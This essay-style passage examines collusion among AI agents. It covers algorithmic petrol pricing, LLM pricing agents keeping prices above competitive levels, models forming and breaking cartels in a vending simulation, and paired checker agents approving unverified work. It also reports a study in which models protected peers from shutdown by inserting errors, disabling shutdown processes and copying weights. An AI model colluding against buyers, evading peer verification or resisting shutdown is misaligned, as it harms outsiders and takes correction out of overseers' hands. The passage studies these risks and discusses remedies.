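An agent that treats its partners well can still do harm because, as Dafoe and colleagues warned, partners can gain by harming outsiders. Collusion is cooperation, usually secret, at someone else's expense. It is explicit when the parties communicate about it and tacit when they don't.

German petrol stations may be a real-world example of tacit collusion. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) had no data on which stations had adopted it, so it inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. It also used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to separate the software's effect from the effects of local reasons for adopting it. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted.

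In their working paper, Assad and her co-authors found that in markets with two stations, margins didn't change when only one station adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent when both did. For a station that had been earning 8 cents a litre, that would be about 2.2 cents more. If better demand forecasting explained the rise, a station that adopted alone should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that the programs learned to avoid competing with each other. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any software firm or petrol brand had behaved anticompetitively.

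Nobody had to train the petrol programs to care about one another, so collusion doesn't require a prosocial preference. But such a preference can make it worse, as a standard pricing model that Lu and colleagues use shows. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and each buyer takes one of them or neither. Suppose each seller values its own profit, plus *a* times its rival's profit, plus *b* times the buyers' surplus (the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay). If each seller sets its best price given the other's, both charge

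*p* = 1 + (1 − *b*) / (4 × (1 − (1 + *a*)*s*))

where *s* is the share of potential buyers that each seller wins at that price. Solving this for several weights gives:

| Weight on rival's profit (*a*) | Weight on buyers (*b*) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.47 (competitive price) |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.93 (monopoly price) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.5 on the other player is enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this market, the same weight raises the price just over halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level, even if the sellers never communicate and meet only once.

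### Language models as sellers

Language models can collude without prosocial training. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being prompted to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents charged about 22 per cent more than the competitive price, while short-sighted ones competed. Patience also helps agents cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so training agents to be patient for that purpose could make them better at keeping prices high.

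Lu and colleagues had pairs of identical agents set prices for 300 rounds, in three runs per condition. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The average prices in the last 20 rounds were:

| Agents | Profit prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

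The moral agents were the best for buyers, which seems to contradict the pricing model. The agents' moral theory implies higher prices, although Lu and colleagues consider the low prices consistent with it. The theory's moral term counts what a seller would earn if its rival acted the same way, and ignores what buyers pay. Two sellers that always charge the same price earn most at 1.93. In a single round, κ = 0.5 has the same effect as *a* = 0.5 and gives a price of 1.71. The moral agents charged less than 1.71 under both prompts, so they must have followed something other than the formula. They may have learned a broader idea of fairness, or three runs may be too few to tell. The result doesn't show that caring about a rival is safe for buyers.

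Trustworthiness can also benefit a cartel. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had three models run competing vending machines in a simulation. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Inc. Russia reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs but broke 11 agreements. The simulated customers got cheaper drinks because the models kept cheating each other, and more trustworthy models could have kept the price at $2.15. The models knew they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently in a real market.

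Some cooperative behaviour does help buyers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, but also that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more willing than GPT-4.1 to compromise with buyers. The buyers in that market were agents that could make their own offers, which drivers at a petrol station usually can't do.

### Agents that protect one another

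Collusion can also weaken safety measures in which one agent checks another's work. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes a study by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which pairs of agents had to see a complete log before approving each other's work. The average log had 5,289 characters, but an agent could send only 1,000 per turn, so complying meant rejecting nearly everything. The agents shared a bonus for correct verdicts, and 85 to 94 per cent of their work was correct, so they had a strong incentive to approve it anyway. Across ten models, collusion appeared in 94 per cent of task sequences. It's debatable how much this resembles a cartel, since the rule barred nearly all approvals and most of the approved work was good.

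In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) changed the circumstances of pairs that had started colluding in this environment. The pairs kept approving unverified work after learning that the reward had stopped. When a new agent replaced one member of a pair and there was no reward, the remaining member still approved unverified work, but the newcomer never did. When the reward was still in place, the new pair also began colluding. Once the agents could send complete logs, former colluders rejected faulty work as reliably as new agents did. This suggests that they had developed a habit of working around the rule, not loyalty to each other.

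*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports behaviour that looks more like loyalty. The researchers gave models a task and information about their past dealings with another model, then observed whether they protected that model from shutdown. All eight models did so in some way, such as by introducing errors into their answers, disabling shutdown processes or copying model weights. Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting peers.

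The models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99 per cent. A disposition to reward cooperators could produce this pattern if a model applied it to other models and disregarded the people in charge. But the experiment doesn't identify the cause, and the models could instead have imitated human loyalty from their training text. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to a swarm of agents working together. The attack doesn't show that cooperative training was responsible.

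### Concern for people outside the deal

The obvious remedy is impartial concern, which means giving weight to everyone affected, not just the agent's partners. In the pricing model, when agents that give their rival a weight of 0.5 also give buyers that weight, the price falls from 1.71 to 1.44, slightly below the competitive level. With full weight on both, the sellers charge only what the product costs them and make no profit, so companies would have little reason to use such agents.

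Taking the buyers into account requires little skill here, because an agent only has to know that higher prices hurt them. The task is harder when the agent doesn't know who the outsiders are. Suppose two delivery agents agree to send their lorries through a quiet street at night. To take the residents into account, the agents have to realise that people live there and that the noise will wake them. This requires knowledge of consequences more than skill at inferring what others are thinking, so it is probably less useful for exploitation than the ability to judge whether a negotiating partner is bluffing.

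A model with impartial concern for others might still protect a peer from shutdown, because it could decide that the peer's interests outweigh the operator's reasons. A norm of leaving shutdown decisions to people would be more reliable because it doesn't require the model to weigh those interests against those reasons.

A norm against collusion can also be effective. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered the patient agents' average price from 22 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it. Sellers are unlikely to keep using an instruction that lowers their prices that much. A more precise rule would tell agents to charge the competitive price. But to follow it, they would have to estimate their rivals' costs and how buyers respond to prices, which are the same estimates a cartel needs to find the monopoly price.
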